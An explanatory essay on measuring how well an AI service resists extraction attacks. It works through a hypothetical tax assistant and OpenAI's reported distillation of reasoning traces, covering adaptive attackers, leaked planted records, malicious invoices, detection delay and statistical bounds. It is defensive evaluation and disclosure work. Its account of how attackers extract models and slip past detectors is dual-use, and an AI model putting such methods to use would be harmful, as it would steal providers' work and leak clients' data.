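OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a controlled comparison for one kind of output, reasoning traces. Two surrogates started from the same pretrained model. One learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see, and the other also learned from the victim's exact reasoning traces.

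The surrogate with the exact traces usually did better after the first stage of training, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report. After further training, it led only when it could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested. With less, the other surrogate did better. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of hacking skills, but the results support that only for attackers with plenty of computing power. They also show only what the traces add to OpenAI's visible outputs, since both surrogates learned from those outputs.

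### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Tally's testers run a set of published attacks without changing them, and will repeat the same set on every new version so the company can compare versions. A second team runs adaptive attacks. The company tells this team how the defences work, and the team can revise its methods after every reply.

Adaptive attackers make many attempts while developing a method, and a success during this stage may be a fluke. Tally's team therefore uses 1,400 of the employee's 2,000 requests on practice records. It then stops changing its method and uses the remaining 600 on the 200 planted records, making three requests in a fresh conversation for each record. It recovers three records, or 1.5%.

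OpenAI's internal test used automated attackers that adapted to the system's replies as they tried to recover reasoning a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. The average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI used six attacking models, and that the success rate of a second type of attack, aimed at the reasoning behind the current request, fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

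These are large improvements, but they are OpenAI's own figures, and both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements. An average over attackers can also understate how often the best one succeeds. If five of the six attacking models never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would be 0.2%, but a real attacker would use the sixth. Even a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker about an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts.

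The testers repeat the parts of the test that involve chance, training every surrogate five times with different random seeds. They alternate attack and control runs so that a change in the service affects both, and they ask the company not to update Tally during the test. The result is still only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, as Allouah and colleagues say of their own adaptive test.

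### What to measure

| Measure | How the testers calculate it | Tally's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gained | Surrogate's score minus the control's, with the victim's score alongside | 65% − 62% = 3 points; Tally 80% |
| Fidelity | Surrogate's agreement with Tally, with the control's agreement alongside | 71%; control 66% |
| Verified private items recovered | Different planted codes recovered, out of all those planted | 3 of 200 |
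| Change in manipulation success | Success rate with Tally's outputs minus the rate with a stand-in | 6% − 2% = 4 points |
| Cost and time per success | Total cost and time, including failures, divided by successes | $1,000 and 14 hours per record |
| Detection delay | Time and requests before the first correct alarm, and items lost by then | 31 hours, 1,700 requests, 2 records |
| False positives | Legitimate accounts flagged, out of all legitimate accounts | 4 of 2,000 |
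| Loss to legitimate users | Change in accuracy, speed and refusals with the defences on | 1.5 points less accurate, 0.4 seconds slower |

The victim's score belongs in the first row because, as Oliynyk and colleagues note, a surrogate's accuracy means little without it. A surrogate with 65% accuracy nearly matches a victim with 66% but is far less accurate than one with 80%. The definitions of capability and fidelity come from Jagielski and colleagues.

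Cost is harder to define. Libon and colleagues count only requests and questions, because the provider can affect those. Oliynyk and colleagues want to count the full cost, including training and the search for good settings, to find out whether stealing a model is cheaper than building one. Tally's testers report both figures. They spent $600 on requests and $2,400 on everything else, so each of the three records cost $200 in requests and $1,000 in total.

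To measure detection delay, the testers don't tell the detection team when the attack starts, and they let it continue after the alarm. The delay in hours is less informative than the number of records lost by the time of the alarm. A detector that takes a week to flag an attack might be good enough if the attack extracts nothing in that time, but Tally's detector took 31 hours, and by then the attack had extracted two of the three records.

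The sample of legitimate accounts has to include honest customers who look suspicious. The US agencies list round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits as signs of distillation. An accountancy firm that subscribed a week before a tax deadline might show both signs, so the testers include traffic from that week. They also follow what happens to the four accounts that Tally wrongly flagged. If the company quietly moves those firms to a weaker model, their accountants will get worse tax advice and won't know to complain.

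### Why an overall score can hide a serious leak

Suppose the company scored each result out of 100, where 100 means the attack achieved nothing, and averaged the scores. It then fixed some problems and repeated the test.

| Asset | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax skill | 97 | 97 |
| Hidden reasoning | 100 | 100 |
| Other firms' documents | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Training records | 100 | 100 |
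| Payment drafts | 94 | 98 |
| Average | 97.9 | 98.3 |

The average went up, but the second version leaked seven of the 200 planted records, up from three in the first. A manager who saw only the average would approve a product more than twice as likely to reveal a client's file to strangers.

Giving the documents a larger weight would help in this case, but the company would have to decide how many points of tax skill are worth one client's bank details. People will disagree about that, and a single score hides the disagreement. Good protection of one asset is also weak evidence that another is protected. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, can guarantee a limit on what a model reveals about any one training record, but according to NIST's classification, it gives no guarantee against extraction of the model itself. The testers therefore report each asset separately and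 list the worst verified leak first.

### What zero successes can prove

The fixed attacks on Tally's hidden reasoning failed 300 times out of 300. If each attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, the testers set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

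p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% per attempt. The true rate could be zero, but if it were above 1%, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

A bound of 1% may be acceptable if an attacker can try only ten times, but an attacker with a million attempts would succeed about 10,000 times at that rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million failures in a row, and at that rate the same attacker would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

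Testing alone can't rule out such a small risk. The company can limit the number of attempts or remove the opportunity. For example, it might give each firm a separate document store that no other firm's copy of Tally has the credentials to open. The testers would then check that the separation worked instead of trying to estimate a tiny probability.

The calculation does not apply to adaptive attempts, because they aren't independent. An attacker who learns something from the 40th attempt has a better chance on the 41st, and once he finds a method that works, he may succeed nearly every time. Failures are related too. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten ideas, each worded in 30 slightly different ways. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have made only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Even that may be too low, since ten ideas from one team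 are not a random sample of what attackers might think of.

For adaptive attacks, it makes more sense to treat each whole campaign as one trial. If 12 teams worked separately, each with the full budget, and none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 22% per campaign for a team of similar skill. Although high, this bound reflects the evidence more accurately than one based on thousands of related requests. Testers should also report how many attempts each success took, because an attack that works on the fifth attempt is much more dangerous than one that takes 5,000.

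The three-point gain in tax skill is also uncertain. Both surrogates answered the same 1,000 questions, so the testers can calculate the margin of error from the questions that only one surrogate got right. If the surrogate trained on Tally's outputs was the only one right on 90 questions, and the control was the only one right on 60, the margin is about 2.4 points either way, which gives a range of 0.6 to 5.4. If each surrogate had answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the margin would be about four points, and the true difference might be zero. Neither margin includes the variation between training runs.

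NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends more advanced methods for this kind of problem, called generalised linear mixed models. These can separate differences between questions from the randomness in a language model's answers. NIST tried them on results from 22 language models and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The results still describe only the questions and attacks that the testers sampled.

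### Disclosure and retesting

The testers tell the company about a verified leak of client records immediately, before finishing their report. After the company fixes the leak, the testers rerun the original attack and give the adaptive team a new budget to look for variations. Rerunning the original attack would not reveal that a fix stops only that method, but the search for variations might.

Other companies may have the same weakness. When Panfilov and colleagues reported that they could recover hidden reasoning, OpenAI confirmed that the attack paths were real, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI also shared its own findings with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and through government channels. If Tally's leak came from a widely used document search program, the program's developers and other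 users would need to know before the testers published anything.

The published report should give the threat model, budgets, controls and results, including the attacks that failed. Oliynyk and colleagues encourage researchers to publish negative results because they save others from repeating the work. They also ask for public code so that others can check results, though they acknowledge that it can help attackers. For a hosted service with real customers, it seems better to give the working attack only to the company and independent reviewers until the problem is fixed.

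### What NIST and the EU require

None of the main US and EU documents sets a maximum for how much an attacker may extract through ordinary queries.

| Document | What it asks for | Extraction metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Nothing compulsory; it classifies attacks and defences | None prescribed |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, 2026) | Voluntary practices for automated benchmarks | Outside its subject |
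| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems | None prescribed |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | A security goal and protections for the most capable general-purpose models | None prescribed |

NIST gives guidance on attacks and on measurement in separate documents. Vassilev and colleagues favour adaptive attacks in their classification and warn that well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and detectors. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, which covers how to define the purpose of an evaluation, run it and report it. Tally's testers could follow that advice for their tax questions, but it doesn't explain how to run an adaptive attack. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

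NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. A draft outline from NIST (2026) covers systems that make predictions. The agency planned to finish the guidance by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). Security controls are protections a company puts in place, and they don't measure how much an attacker can still get.

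Article 15 is legally binding, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Tally probably isn't one, though a version that scored clients for loans could be. Providers must state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used. The system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its protections must cover attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Under the article, providers decide what is appropriate, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

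Signing the EU code is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so it would not apply to a small company like Tally's. Signatories define which attackers their security should withstand, and they protect the model's parameters from theft and unauthorised access. These measures mostly address stolen files, insiders and badly secured interfaces, but a rival can train a surrogate on ordinary replies without accessing the parameters.

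The code contains one counterfactual rule, which exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download the parameters of a more capable model. The reasoning resembles the comparison with freely available outputs, since theft adds less danger when the thief could have downloaded something better. But the rule compares whole models, so it could exempt Tally for being worse than an open model overall, even if Tally has the only good collection of payroll answers.

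A company could use Tally's test as evidence under any of these documents, but passing it would not prove compliance.

### Common thresholds or thresholds for each use

Common thresholds would make products easier to compare. If one vendor accepts a 1% leak and another accepts 0.1%, both can advertise that they passed, and a customer may not notice the difference. Companies that set their own limits can also do so after seeing the results. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence with a vague threat model can give regulators and lawyers false assurance, and might set back the protection of intellectual property more than having no defence would.

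The case for setting thresholds by use is that the same extraction rate can cause very different amounts of harm. A 1% chance of revealing a medical file is alarming, but the same chance of revealing a recipe assistant's instructions hardly matters. The number of attempts matters too, since a service open to the public faces far more of them than one used by 20 employees. A universal limit loose enough for recipe assistants would not protect medical files, so the limit would have to be strict enough for hospitals, which would burden everyone else.

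Testers also have no agreed method on which to base a common threshold. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI bodies, excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results. A 1% threshold means little if one tester counts requests, another counts accounts, and a third tries only fixed attacks.

It would be more sensible to standardise the measurements first and let the limits vary with the use. Every company would report the same measures, with the budget, controls and uncertainty for each. It would also publish its own limits before the test began. Tally's company might choose these:

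| Asset | Accept the new version if | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other firms' documents | The attackers recover no planted records | Fail: 3 recovered |
| Payment drafts | Fewer than 1% of malicious invoices succeed | Fail: 6% |
| Tax skill | The gain that depends on Tally is below 6 points, even at the top of its range | Pass: 5.4 points |
| Hidden reasoning | The upper bound for fixed attacks is below 0.1% per attempt | Undecided: 0 of 300 gives 1% |

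The last row needs a third outcome besides pass and fail. It sets a limit on the upper bound instead of just requiring that every attack fail, so a company can't improve its chances of passing by running fewer attacks, because a short test leaves the bound high. Tally's testers would need about 3,000 independent failed attacks to meet this limit.

The payment limit applies to the full 6%, not just to the four points that depended on Tally's outputs, because a firm that sends money to a fraudster loses the same amount whether or not he learned anything from Tally first.
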